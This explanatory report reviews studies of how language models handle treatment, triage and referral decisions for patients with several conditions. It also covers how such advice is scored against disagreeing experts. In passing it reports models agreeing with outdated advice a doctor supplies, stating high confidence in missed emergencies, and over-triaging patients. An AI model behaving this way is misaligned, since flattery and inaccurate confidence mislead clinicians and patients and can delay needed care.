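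GPT-4o accepted current advice 90% of the time but rejected outdated advice only 40% of the time. Its overall score of 65% was the highest of the seven models, but a model that accepted all the advice would score 50%. Model size did not help much, since the small Ministral-8B rejected outdated advice most often, at 80%.

Looking up current guidelines did not always help, and it made two small models contradict themselves more often, perhaps because the retrieved text resembled both the outdated advice and the current version. Results improved most when the researchers also trained the models to prefer current recommendations.

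The test uses conflicts between two versions of one guideline, so it doesn't show whether a model can choose between treating the 78-year-old's knees and protecting her kidneys. It is still relevant to her drugs, because the kidney function below which guidelines advise against SGLT2 inhibitors has changed, and a model that agrees with whichever limit the doctor mentions is no help. All seven models tested are now old, and newer ones may agree less readily.

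### Why the results differ so much

The gap between 90% on diets and 47% on medication reviews may reflect differences between the tasks as well as the models. The dietary cases listed every relevant diagnosis, drug and test result, with instructions to consider them together. In the NHS study, the model had to find the problems in a record that might cover decades, and the most useful fact was often missing. This may also be why scores fell with complexity in the NHS study but not with the number of conditions in the dietary one.

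Scoring methods account for much of the remaining difference in results. Göz and colleagues gave credit for each item, whereas the NHS figure of 46.9% counts only fully correct responses. The dietary cases with two conflicting conditions had about 12 checklist items each. If a model has a 90% chance of satisfying each item, and its errors are independent, it will satisfy all 12 only 28% of the time. In the NHS study, the same model's scores on the same patients ranged from 100% for noticing a problem to 34% for handling it perfectly.

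The tests also differ in the answers they allow. In DriftMedQA, the model can only agree or disagree, so a tendency to agree greatly lowers its score. Wu, Chen and colleagues gave credit for alternatives that a clinician found acceptable, but deducted points for omitting inferior options. For a doctor choosing a system, the NHS method is closest to real use. It would be worth repeating with a 2026 model, full notes and several reviewers who assess each case before seeing the model's answers.

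None of these tests let the model question a patient before giving advice. Normand and colleagues cite work in which Google's AMIE, a system built for medical conversations, outperformed primary care doctors on 30 of 32 measures of diagnosis and communication in simulated interviews. Such a system could have asked the woman on verapamil why she was taking it, but it might not have, given how poorly GPT-5.6 chose its questions in CLIMB.

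### Whose priorities the advice follows

Any choice between conflicting treatments implies a judgement about which outcome is worse, even if the model never states one. Suppose a model recommends rivaroxaban to someone with a 3% risk of another clot. Under the formula from Djulbegovic and colleagues, with the trial figures given earlier, that advice is right only if the patient considers a bleed no more than about half as bad as a clot. Most patients consider it worse than that, so the model would be recommending the wrong treatment for them even if its facts were all correct.

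The NHS model's advice to restart four drugs in a frail 80-year-old woman likewise put preventing future illness above her comfort and the burden of treatment. Nobody had given the model her preferences. A sensible doctor would ask for them, or at least make the advice conditional, recommending that she restart the statin if living longer matters most to her but not if she would rather take fewer tablets.

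There is limited evidence that models adapt when they know what a patient wants. In 12 of the dietary cases, the patient planned to fast during Ramadan, and the judges scored the proprietary models' advice on fasting 4.7 to 5.0 out of 5. The models responded to a stated plan, but these scores don't show whether they would accept a somewhat worse medical result because the patient preferred it, which is much harder.

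Normand and colleagues tested whether stating a patient's race, which should rarely affect the advice, would change its quality. They added a line to each record saying that the patient was White, Asian or Black, and the average scores were almost identical. This is reassuring, although the three versions could have received different recommendations and still scored about the same.

The same method could test whether advice follows a patient's priorities. Researchers could describe the 78-year-old twice, once as someone who most wants to walk without pain and once as someone who most wants to stay off dialysis. The advice about her knees should change with her priorities, while the advice about her breathing tonight should stay the same. The researchers would have to repeat each version many times, because a model whose advice varies from run to run will sometimes appear to follow her wishes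 by chance.

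## Recognising an unclear case and handing it over

A doctor who is unsure what to do for the 78-year-old can ask her another question, call a cardiologist, or let her choose between two reasonable plans. A program can do the same, but only if something in its output shows that the case is unclear. Language models do this unreliably. One health chatbot recommended care that was not urgent enough in half of its answers to a set of test emergencies. When 15 other chatbots misjudged psychiatric cases, they nearly always recommended care that was too urgent.

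### Three reasons for doubt

A program may be missing a fact. If nobody has recorded the woman's ibuprofen, the program should ask her what she takes, because she can answer in seconds and a specialist would have to ask anyway. Facts are often missing outside research settings. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes a study in which a language model triaged cases accurately on its own but did far worse when real people supplied the information, partly because they left things out.

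Her case may also be unlike anything in the program's training data. Asking more questions won't fix that, so the program should defer to a clinician. This kind of uncertainty is hard to detect, because a program trained on data from almost no patients like her can still produce an ordinary-looking probability.

Sometimes the facts are clear but two options are close in value. A specialist can't settle whether less knee pain is worth a slightly higher risk of dialysis, so the program should describe both options and let the patient choose.

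### Calibration

A program's probabilities can help it decide when to defer if they are calibrated. To check this, researchers group patients by the probability the program gave and count how many turned out to have the disease. Here are invented results for 400 breathless patients:

| Stated chance of pneumonia | Patients | Had pneumonia | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 12 | 12% |
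| 30% | 100 | 29 | 29% |
| 70% | 100 | 68 | 68% |
| 95% | 100 | 74 | 74% |

The program is well calibrated in the first three rows but overconfident in the last. A doctor who trusted the 95% in that row might skip a test that a quarter of these patients needed.

Good calibration isn't enough. Pneumonia was present in 183 of the 400 patients, so a program that gave everyone a 46% chance would be almost perfectly calibrated but couldn't distinguish patients with pneumonia from those without it. Good average calibration can also hide errors in a subgroup. Suppose 20 of the patients in the 70% row also have heart failure, and only eight of those 20 have pneumonia. The program then gives patients like the 78-year-old a 70% chance of pneumonia when only 40% of them have it, although the row as a whole looks well calibrated.

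### When to hand over

A program should hand over a case when the expected loss from its best action exceeds the penalty for referral. The loss is how far the result falls short of what the right treatment would have achieved. With the scores used earlier for the 78-year-old, waiting is the best action before the ultrasound scan, with an expected loss of 6.8. If the scan shows fluid, the best action is to give the diuretic, with an expected loss of about 2.9. If it shows none, the best action is to give fluids, with an expected loss of 1.8. If the penalty for referral is 2.5 points, to account for delay and a specialist's time, the program should hand her over if the scan shows fluid and otherwise go ahead with giving fluids.

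This version of the rule assumes that the specialist is always right. If the specialist's decision also had an expected loss of 1.5, the total loss from referral would be 4 points, and the program should go ahead even when the scan shows fluid. The rule also depends on the program's own probabilities, so it can fail when a case is unlike the training data. Detecting such cases needs a separate check, such as counting the similar patients in the training data.

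In triage (deciding how urgently someone needs care), the choice is often just whether to refer, so the treatment threshold from decision analysis applies. If a missed emergency is R times as bad as a needless referral, the program should refer when the probability of an emergency is above 1/(1 + R).

*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) uses this formula in reverse. It asks a model for the probability that a patient needs emergency care and for a recommendation, then works out which value of R would explain the model's choices. It also tells the model to adopt a particular R and checks whether its decisions change. A hospital could use the same procedure to check whether a model's priorities match its own.

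### Errors and the share of cases decided

Deferral helps only if the program passes on the cases it would have got wrong. Researchers check this by ranking cases by confidence and plotting the error rate against the share of cases the program decides. Suppose a program gets 200 of 1,000 patients wrong when it decides every case:

| Share decided | Patients decided | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
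| 100% | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| 80% | 800 | 96 | 12% |
| 50% | 500 | 20 | 4% |

If the system's confidence were unrelated to whether it was right, its error rate on the cases it kept would stay near 20% however many it passed on. If its confidence perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones, that rate would reach zero once it had passed on the 200 cases it got wrong.

The curve doesn't show which patients' cases the program decides. If the 500 cases it passes on include nearly everyone with several conditions, the 4% error rate applies mostly to patients with simpler cases. Researchers should therefore draw a separate curve for patients with several conditions.

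### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers instead of a single one, and guarantees how often, on average, the set contains the right answer. Suppose a hospital has 99 past patients with confirmed diagnoses and wants sets that include the true diagnosis at least 90% of the time. It looks up the probability the program gave each patient's true diagnosis and ranks these 99 numbers from highest to lowest. If the 90th is 8%, the set for each new patient contains every diagnosis the program rates at 8% or more.

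If the 78-year-old's scan shows fluid, the probability is 67.5% for heart failure alone and 26.7% for both conditions together. Infection alone (5%) and neither condition (0.8%) fall below the cut-off. The set therefore contains "heart failure alone" and "both", which call for different treatments, and this is a clear reason to hand the case over. A program that listed only single diseases could not have included "both".

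The guarantee holds only if new patients come from the same population as the 99, and even then only on average. Suppose that of 1,000 patients, 950 have common combinations of conditions and get a correct set 92% of the time, while the other 50 have rare combinations and get one only 52% of the time. The program then produces 874 + 26 = 900 correct sets, which meets the 90% guarantee even though almost half the patients with rare combinations get a wrong set.

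The hospital could calculate a separate cut-off for each combination, but a 90% guarantee would require at least nine confirmed cases of each. With fewer, the method has to include every diagnosis. With exactly nine, the cut-off is the lowest of the nine probabilities, so one unusual case can make the sets too large to be useful.

Sets can also be long because the model is weak. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) applied conformal methods to language models on medical questions. In one of its tests, Qwen3-32B was 59% accurate and its sets averaged 3.5 answers, while the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B was 24% accurate and its sets averaged 4.9 answers.

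### Signals from language models

Asking a language model how sure it is, which might be the simplest way to find out, was almost useless in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026). The chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of answers, including all 23 in which they missed an emergency. In Normand and colleagues' study of medication reviews, overconfidence was the most common kind of failure.

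Another signal is the probability the model gives each token (a word or part of a word) as it writes. If the model has to answer with a letter, its probability for that letter can serve as a measure of confidence, provided the developer makes it available. But this is the probability that the model writes the letter, which may differ from the probability that the answer is right. In free text, many wordings can express the same advice, so the probability of any one wording is a poor measure of confidence in the advice.

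The letter a model chooses may not match the advice it would give in its own words. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, described the same asthma attack to five models, testing each 25 times with lettered options and 25 times with free answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the letter for emergency care, but it recommended emergency care all 25 times when it could answer freely. GPT-5.2 recommended it four times with letters and 25 times without. Both Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

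A third method is to run the model several times and see whether its answers agree. Penn LDI, a health research institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a 2025 study by Landon, Savage and colleagues that tested this with four hospital scenarios that had no single correct answer. They gave each scenario to six models five times. The models disagreed with each other, as six doctors probably would, but they also often contradicted their own earlier answers. OpenEvidence, a system built for medical use, was the most consistent. Four scenarios are too few to show how common the problem is, but a doctor who asked only once would not have seen this inconsistency.

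Newer models seem fairly consistent on simpler questions. In July 2026, Xiao, Liao and colleagues asked three chatbots the same 150 questions about breathing problems twice, about ten days apart (*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, 2026). ChatGPT-5.5 gave consistent advice on 94.0% of the questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash on 89.3% and Grok 4.1 on 84.7%.

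If an AI system gives different answers when it is run again on the same case, that is a good reason to hand the case over, but consistent answers are only weak evidence that it is right. When Weilnhammer and colleagues ran their chatbots three times on the same messages, the answers were nearly identical (a correlation of 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement). Yet the chatbots chose the right level of urgency only 53% of the time, and running them again would have caught few of the errors.

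Rewording the case is a harder test than repeating the same prompt. *Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage* (2024) distinguishes repeatability (agreement when the prompt stays the same) from reproducibility (agreement when it changes). According to *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), even strong models change their triage advice when the patient's text changes in clinically irrelevant ways.

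### Whether models decline to answer

Bedi and colleagues (2025) took 100 multiple-choice medical questions and replaced the familiar correct answer with "None of the other answers", according to The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*. A clinician confirmed that this was the only right choice in 68 of them. PCMED Project's *How Robust are Large Language Models in the Medical Setting?* lists the six models tested, which included DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B. Scimex's *AI may be good at parroting medical answers* reports that DeepSeek got six of the 68 wrong and Llama 26, though these counts may instead be the fall in correct answers compared with the original questions.

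The result suggests that some models relied on recognising a familiar answer. But "none of the other answers" was still a correct option on the list, so a model could reach it by ruling out the rest. When a patient's case has no correct answer yet, a model needs to recognise that it should not choose one.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 20 sets of questions, including some with unknown answers, missing information or false premises. Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer, and training models to reason made them worse at it, by 24% on average. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did well on Bedi's test, but the two results are compatible because working through the options helps only when one of them is right.

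*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models contain an internal signal of whether a problem can be solved, but their answers often don't reflect it. If this holds for clinical cases, developers could use the signal to trigger a handover. These two studies used models from 2025 or earlier and covered much more than medicine, so they are weak evidence about what current models would do with a patient. *Knowing When to Abstain*, a newer paper on medical questions, reports that in one condition Qwen3-32B abstained only 2% of the time although its accuracy was 59%.

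In *MediQ* (2024), which deals with missing facts, one program plays a patient and another plays an expert who starts with partial information. *ALFA* (2025) describes the expert as three modules: one decides whether the information is sufficient, one asks questions and one gives the final answer. MediQ tries several ways of measuring confidence, including a yes-or-no question, a number from 0 to 1, and a scale with definitions. On that scale, "very confident" means that all the evidence supports the answer and is enough to rule out the others. Unlike a bare request for confidence, such definitions give the model criteria to check.

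The MediQ expert can ask for more information but must eventually answer, so the test doesn't cover cases that should go to a doctor. *KnowGuard* (2025) replaces MediQ's multiple-choice questions with open ones and searches a database of medical facts before deciding whether to abstain. The open questions are closer to practice, because a doctor seeing the 78-year-old has no list of four answers to choose from.

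### ChatGPT Health and missed emergencies

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a chatbot that gives health advice to the public. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested it on 30 scenarios, each written with and without measurements such as blood tests. They made 16 versions of each, varying details such as the patient's race and whether friends or relatives had played down the symptoms. The chatbot had to choose between four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department immediately.

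It under-triaged patients in 33 of 64 emergency responses (52%), telling them to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when they needed more urgent care. It also over-triaged patients in 65% of responses to those who could have stayed at home, though it never sent them to the emergency department.

The 52% comes from only two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one answer, the chatbot identified raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor breathing, but countered that the patient could still speak in full sentences. The chatbot made no such errors in 128 responses to classic emergencies such as stroke and meningitis.

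The study also included unclear cases, in which two neighbouring levels of urgency were acceptable. When these were "within 24 to 48 hours" and "emergency department now", the chatbot chose the less urgent one 73% of the time. Reassurance from friends or relatives raised the share of changed answers in unclear cases from 3% to 13%. Nearly all the changed answers were still acceptable, but a safe system should not rely on a relative's opinion to settle a doubtful case.

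Fraile Navarro and colleagues objected that the test differed from the way people ordinarily use a health chatbot. The chatbot had to choose one letter, rely only on the information in the message, and ask no clarifying questions.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues partly tested this objection by giving the same vignettes to six other models. They could not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in Australia. Their results on the four emergency vignettes depended heavily on the format:

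| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with explanation | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter | 21% |

In the rewritten cases, every free-text answer counted as under-triage included advice to be seen the same day. Many also included advice to go to the emergency department if, for example, a glucose reading was high. This advice was scored as "within 24 to 48 hours". Fraile Navarro and colleagues had first argued that natural wording improves triage, but dropped that general claim after this closer test.

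The retest is good evidence that 52% is not a general rate of missed emergencies. It doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe, though, because the other models also usually chose the lower level for the asthma patient without measurements. Fraile Navarro's clinician thought that level was defensible, while Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote that no experienced clinician would delay. Conditional advice is also safe only if the patient can do the check and act on the result. The most useful next experiment would let the patient answer questions, which neither study did.

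Another product, OpenEvidence, is meant for doctors and did better on the original test (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026, *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*). Weilnhammer and colleagues report that it under-triaged 12.5% of emergencies, all of them cases without measurements.

### Referring everyone

A program that sent everyone to the emergency department would miss no emergencies. It would have scored 50% overall in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, where 25 of the 50 cases needed emergency care. Among 1,000 ordinary users, of whom perhaps 20 have an emergency, it would send 980 people to hospital unnecessarily and make the 20 who needed help wait longer.

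The 15 chatbots that Weilnhammer and colleagues tested in March 2026 showed the same tendency, though less strongly. They missed 5.5% of psychiatric emergencies, but 97% of their errors were ratings that were too urgent. When a patient needed to be seen within a week, they chose the right level only 20% of the time, and four chatbots never did. Those that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more. The chatbots did best on emergencies, so a lack of extreme cases in the training data can't be a general explanation, although Ramaswamy and colleagues suggested it was why ChatGPT Health failed at the extremes.

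Much of the problem came from where the chatbots set the cut-offs between urgency levels. They ranked the cases in much the same order, and when the researchers adjusted each chatbot's cut-offs, accuracy improved without more missed emergencies. The adjustment worked on reworded versions of the same cases but still needs testing on new cases. If it works on those too, a clinic could correct this bias without retraining the model.

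The right threshold for referring a patient depends on hospital capacity. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test of triage in Nigerian primary care, scores models under different referral scenarios. In one, hospitals have plenty of capacity and a missed emergency carries a penalty of 50. If a needless referral carries a penalty of 1, the model should refer when the probability of an emergency reaches about 2%. In another, hospitals are nearly full and a needless referral carries a penalty of 8. If the penalty for a missed emergency were then 16, the threshold would be 33%. A model that suits one town could therefore refer too many or too few patients in another.

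Developers can guard against both failures by setting limits for each before they test. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* did this for a system called PHA, which met its limit for over-triage but failed its limits for under-triage. A single accuracy figure could have hidden that difference. For a program that advises on patients like the 78-year-old, developers could also usefully set a limit for the share of patients with several conditions whom it passes to a doctor.

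## Scoring decisions on which experts disagree

If a program decides the 78-year-old's case instead of passing it on, someone has to judge the decision, and her own doctors might not agree on what the right one was. Researchers have several ways of dealing with this disagreement, but most work best on the parts of a case that experts agree about.

### How far doctors differ

Two doctors may disagree about a patient's treatment because one of them has made a mistake. They may also agree on every fact and still disagree about the treatment, because no trial covers patients like this one or because one doctor worries more about bleeding and the other about a stroke. Rechecking the facts settles only the first kind of disagreement.

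Figures on how far many doctors agree about the same patient with several conditions are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), which introduces NOHARM, a test built from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. For each case, three doctors rated possible actions from 1 (seriously harmful) to 9 (seriously harmful to leave out). On actions that the doctors considered appropriate or inappropriate, the three ratings were within two points of each other 95.5% of the time.

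This figure probably overstates agreement on unclear cases. It leaves out actions in the uncertain middle of the scale, and the test included a case only if every specialist who reviewed it approved both the case and the recommended answer. The figure also treats ratings of 7, 8 and 9 as agreeing with each other, although they mean that omitting the action could cause mild, moderate and severe harm respectively.

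Specialists disagreed more at an earlier stage of the same work. When they reviewed the cases and accompanying advice, they made minor changes to the advice or added missing details in 61% of cases, typically an extra test or another acceptable option. Specialists seem to agree fairly well on which actions are dangerous, but they often add to each other's plans.

### What to compare a decision with

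The easiest reference standard to obtain is what the patient's doctor did, because hospital records contain millions of such decisions. But a program that copied the doctor's mistakes would score well, as with the medication recommenders described earlier.

A single patient's outcome is weak evidence of whether a decision was sound, though outcomes seem a fairer standard than expert agreement. If one plan gives the 78-year-old a 10% risk of death and another gives her 14%, she will probably survive on either, and the first is the better choice even if she dies on it. Average outcomes over many patients are more informative, provided the patients who received each treatment were otherwise alike. Meeting that condition was the main difficulty with the sepsis policies.

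A single expert can consider a patient's whole situation and explain the verdict. But the expert may have unusual habits or be wrong, as the reviewer in the NHS study probably was about the statin.

A panel reduces the influence of any one doctor, but adding up its votes can produce a plan that nobody supports. Suppose three doctors all think a patient should take only two of three drugs, but each would leave out a different one. Each drug then gets two of the three votes. A scoring key based on the majority would require all three drugs, which every doctor on the panel thinks is too many.

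A set of acceptable plans avoids this because each plan is kept intact. Someone still has to decide which plans belong in the set, and the scoring has to treat them as alternatives. The scoring in the four multimorbidity cases described earlier instead deducted points for omitting inferior options. Experts who disagree about the best plan can often agree on which actions would be dangerous, so a list of actions to avoid is probably the most reliable part of any reference standard.

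### The script concordance test

The script concordance test, used in medical education, is scored in a way that accounts for disagreement among experts. It measures how closely a person's judgments match those of a panel, and gives partial credit for answers that fewer panel members chose. A "script" is a doctor's organised knowledge of an illness, including its typical signs and treatments.

*Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) explains how to write this kind of test. Each case describes a situation that even experts could not settle with the information given. The examinee reads an option that a doctor is considering, then a new fact, and rates how the fact affects the option on a scale from −2 to +2. For a treatment, −2 can mean "strongly contraindicated", 0 "neither more nor less indicated" and +2 "strongly indicated".

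The panel members answer the same questions separately. The credit for each answer is

credit = number of panel members who chose it / number who chose the most popular answer

Suppose the doctor is considering furosemide for the 78-year-old and then learns that her kidney function has fallen by a third since last month. An invented panel of 20 doctors might answer like this:

| Effect on the case for furosemide | Panel members | Credit |
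|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| −1 | 10 | 1 |
| 0 | 6 | 0.6 |
| +1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| +2 | 0 | 0 |

The three doctors who chose +1 may have a good reason, because a failing heart can itself impair the kidneys, and removing fluid sometimes helps. An examinee who agrees with them gets 0.3.

The panel members themselves would average only 0.73 on this question: (1 × 0.1 + 10 × 1 + 6 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.3) / 20. A score of 65% on such a test therefore doesn't mean that a third of the answers were wrong, and it can be interpreted only by comparing it with doctors' scores on the same questions.

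Fournier and colleagues recommend 15 to 20 panel members for important exams, because smaller panels give less reliable scores. *Pain Management in Older Adults*, which tested decisions much like the one about the 78-year-old's knees, used 13 geriatricians. *ER-Reason* (2025), which tests language models on emergency department notes, used only three doctors because the work took a lot of time from scarce specialists. Under the standard formula, if three doctors gave three different answers, each answer would earn full credit.

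### How language models scored

For the preprint *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, McCoy and colleagues collected 750 of these questions from ten sets used in several countries and gave them to four models from 2024. GPT-4o scored 63.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 58.8%, o1-preview 58.5% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 54.4%. The researchers compared the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 fully qualified specialists. The models did at least as well as students on several of the exams, but not as well as senior residents or specialists.

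Although o1-preview reasons before it answers and has succeeded at diagnosis, it surprisingly did worse than GPT-4o. Overconfidence may explain this; AusDoc's *AI can’t beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* gives it as the reason models often scored below senior residents in the published study. According to ICT&health's *Study*, McCoy concludes that advanced models often misjudge uncertainty, overemphasize trivial details and fail to change their conclusions when the patient's information changes.

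The scoring heavily penalizes overconfidence. In the furosemide example, a model that answered −2 would get 0.1, even though most of the panel also judged that the new fact counted against the drug. Some of the models' lost marks may therefore come from how strongly they stated a judgment rather than from misunderstanding the medicine. That would still matter in a clinic, where "use less" and "never use" are very different advice.

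These models are now old. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models, includes the same 750 questions, so newer models can be scored by the same rules.

### What is wrong with the test

An examinee can do fairly well on a script concordance test without knowing any medicine. In *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores*, Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2018) calculated that someone who answered 0 to every question on three real tests would score 52% to 53%, while real examinees averaged 59% to 68%. On the radiation oncology test, this person would slightly outscore the average medical student. Lubarsky and colleagues found no sign that any real group of examinees did this. Gemini 1.5 Pro's 54.4% looks poor next to these scores, but the comparison is rough because the questions may have been different.

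One remedy is to remove questions that most of the panel answered with 0. When Lubarsky and colleagues cut these to under 7% of the oncology test, the score for answering 0 to every question fell to about 34%. But these questions test whether an examinee can recognise an irrelevant fact, and McCoy reports that difficulty doing so is one of the weaknesses of language models.

*Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region* reports that the five-point scale can also lead the panel itself to misunderstand and misjudge questions, and that Lineberry and colleagues therefore recommend a three-point scale. On that scale, the overconfident answer about furosemide would get full credit, because it would fall in the same category as −1. Random guessing also scored higher on Lubarsky's three tests, at 44% to 54% with the three-point scale compared with 36% to 43% with the five-point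 scale.

A more basic objection is that the test gives credit to answers that contradict each other. If the fall in kidney function makes furosemide riskier for the 78-year-old, the three doctors who chose +1 are wrong, and anyone who makes the same mistake still gets credit. If those three are right, the majority is wrong but its answer gets full credit. The score measures agreement with experts, which is useful evidence of good judgment only when the experts are usually right.

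The test also covers less disagreement than its design suggests. Fournier and colleagues say that questions on which the panel is widely split add noise and are not useful, so a careful test writer will remove them. The examinee also judges only the effect of a supplied fact, so a high score would not show that a model could find that fact or make a plan.

### NOHARM and the harm of leaving things out

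*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) points out that most comparisons between doctors and AI use simulated or carefully structured cases and don't establish safety in real care. NOHARM, which scores a whole plan, comes somewhat closer to real care because its 100 cases began as real consultations, ten from each of ten specialties. Doctors changed details to protect the patients' identities and added information where a case was too unclear to answer.

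Wu and colleagues asked eight language models for good and bad suggestions on each case, which produced 17,278 possible actions. They merged similar ones, leaving 4,249, or about 42 per case, for the specialists to rate. A good action that none of the eight models suggested may be missing from the list, so a system could get no credit for proposing it.

A rating of 7 or more means that a plan should include the action, and 3 or less means that it should not. Ratings of 1 and 9 indicate potentially severe harm only if all three doctors agree. In the overall score, a moderate harm counts 8 times as much as a mild one, and a severe harm counts 24 times as much as a mild one.

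Suppose the 78-year-old is home again and her family doctor asks a kidney specialist about her knees. The scoring key might look like this:

| Action | Potential harm | Weight | In the model's plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop ibuprofen | Severe if omitted | 24 | Yes |
| Test kidney function and potassium | Severe if omitted | 24 | Yes |
| See her again within a week | Moderate if omitted | 8 | No |
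| Advise her to eat less salt | Mild if omitted | 1 | Yes |
| Start a strong sedating painkiller | Moderate if given | 8 | Yes |

The plan covers 49 of the 57 points for appropriate actions, so its recall is 86%. The actions it recommends also total 57 points, of which 49 are for appropriate actions, so its precision and F1 score are 86% too. If the plan included the follow-up visit but omitted stopping ibuprofen, its recall would fall to 33/57, or 58%.

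The first version of NOHARM, from December 2025, tested 31 models. The worst had potential for severe harm in 22.2% of cases, and 76.6% of severe errors were omissions. The July 2026 revision gives its main results for 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% of cases for the best system to 24.6% for the worst, and more than 80% of severe errors were omissions. The two versions tested different sets of systems, so the figures do not show whether models became safer.

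A plan to do nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. Every system did better, but the worst one reduced that share by only a third. This baseline is useful because doing nothing would get a perfect score on a test that counted only harmful recommendations.

The clinical tools did better than the leading general models as a group. AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) claims that the company's own product, LiSA, had the top F1 score, 86.15%, and the 2.9% severe error rate. In *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety* (2026), Amit Phull, Doximity's chief medical officer, says that its tool outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Both companies have an interest in the result. Their claims fit the paper's general finding, but Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in severe error rates among the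 four clinical tools, so LiSA's lower rate may be due to chance.

### How much the NOHARM scores mean

Omissions make up a large share of the errors partly because the marking was strict. Many of the missing actions were advice to the patient or follow-up, and an action that a plan implied but did not state often counted as missing. A specialist answering a colleague might also leave out steps the colleague would obviously take. General models improved when their instructions asked for complete advice, which suggests that some omissions occurred because the original instructions didn't make clear how much detail the doctor wanted.

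The weights are also hard to interpret. Wu and colleagues chose 1, 8 and 24 because nearby values produced similar rankings of the models. That makes the ranking more dependable, but it is no reason to think that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one for any particular patient.

In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to nivolumab, a drug that helps the immune system attack cancer, but wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and involving her cancer doctor and an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested cautiously trying the drug again, citing her wishes and the lack of alternatives. Wu and colleagues present the first answer as stronger, and most doctors would probably agree. But NOHARM's answer key is the same whatever the patient wants, so it cannot show whether a model would adjust its advice to a patient's priorities.

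NOHARM's biggest limitation for the 78-year-old's case is that it gives little weight to the decisions that are hardest to score. Actions rated 4 to 6 have no harm category and count a third as much as a mild harm. The cases also come from outpatient care, where the problems were puzzling but usually not urgent, so the results may not apply to someone who arrives at the emergency department with low blood pressure.

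### Doctors on the same cases

The 2025 version compared the models with ten physicians. For the revised version, Wu and colleagues recruited 101 American generalists, who each wrote plans for six cases. In random order, they did two cases with ordinary references and no AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked.

The doctors scored modestly higher when they could use AI, but still below the leading models working alone. Some doctors with access to AI never used it, and the rest sent it an average of only 1.8 messages per case. They often left GPT-5.4's good suggestions out of their plans. If they had included all of its suggestions, the combined plans would have outscored both the doctors' own plans and the suggestions GPT-5.4 gave them.

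This shows that the doctors and the model missed different things, not that doctors should accept every suggestion. NOHARM rewards long, complete plans, and a busy doctor may not write down every routine step. The key also omits cost and largely omits the burden on the patient, though either can be a good reason to leave something out.

### Language models as graders

Specialists could not mark tens of thousands of plans by hand, so NOHARM uses language models to grade them. Gemini 3 Flash lists the actions in each plan and matches them to the key, and Gemini 3.5 Flash checks the result. Wu and colleagues compared this grader with three doctors on 1,410 labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.804 between the grader and the doctors, and 0.784 among the doctors themselves.

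A grader might give higher scores to models from its own company or to answers written in its own style. Wu and colleagues tried graders from Anthropic and Google, and both still rated OpenAI's models highest. This is some evidence against company bias, but all language models could share a bias toward certain writing styles.

The high agreement was on a fairly easy task, because the specialists had already decided which actions were good and the grader only had to find them in the text. The graders in the dietary study also had a checklist. A language model grading the 78-year-old's plan without a checklist would have to judge whether less pain is worth a risk to her kidneys. If the grader and the model it was grading made the same questionable trade-off, their agreement could be mistaken for accuracy.

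### Measures for patients with several conditions

Tests of treatment plans for multimorbidity can also measure a plan's effects directly, by counting how many of the patient's goals the plan addresses, how many treatment conflicts it adds and how many medicines it requires. Suppose the 78-year-old now takes only furosemide and an anticoagulant, and has three goals: less knee pain, easier breathing and no stroke.

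| Plan | Goals addressed | Conflicts added | Medicines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart ibuprofen and add a drug to protect her stomach | 3 of 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Add paracetamol | 3 of 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Change nothing | 2 of 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Stop the anticoagulant | 1 of 3 | 0 | 1 |

Ibuprofen adds four conflicts, one each with her heart failure, her kidney disease, furosemide and the anticoagulant. Paracetamol looks best here, but the last plan has the fewest medicines and adds no conflicts. Researchers therefore need to report all the measures together.

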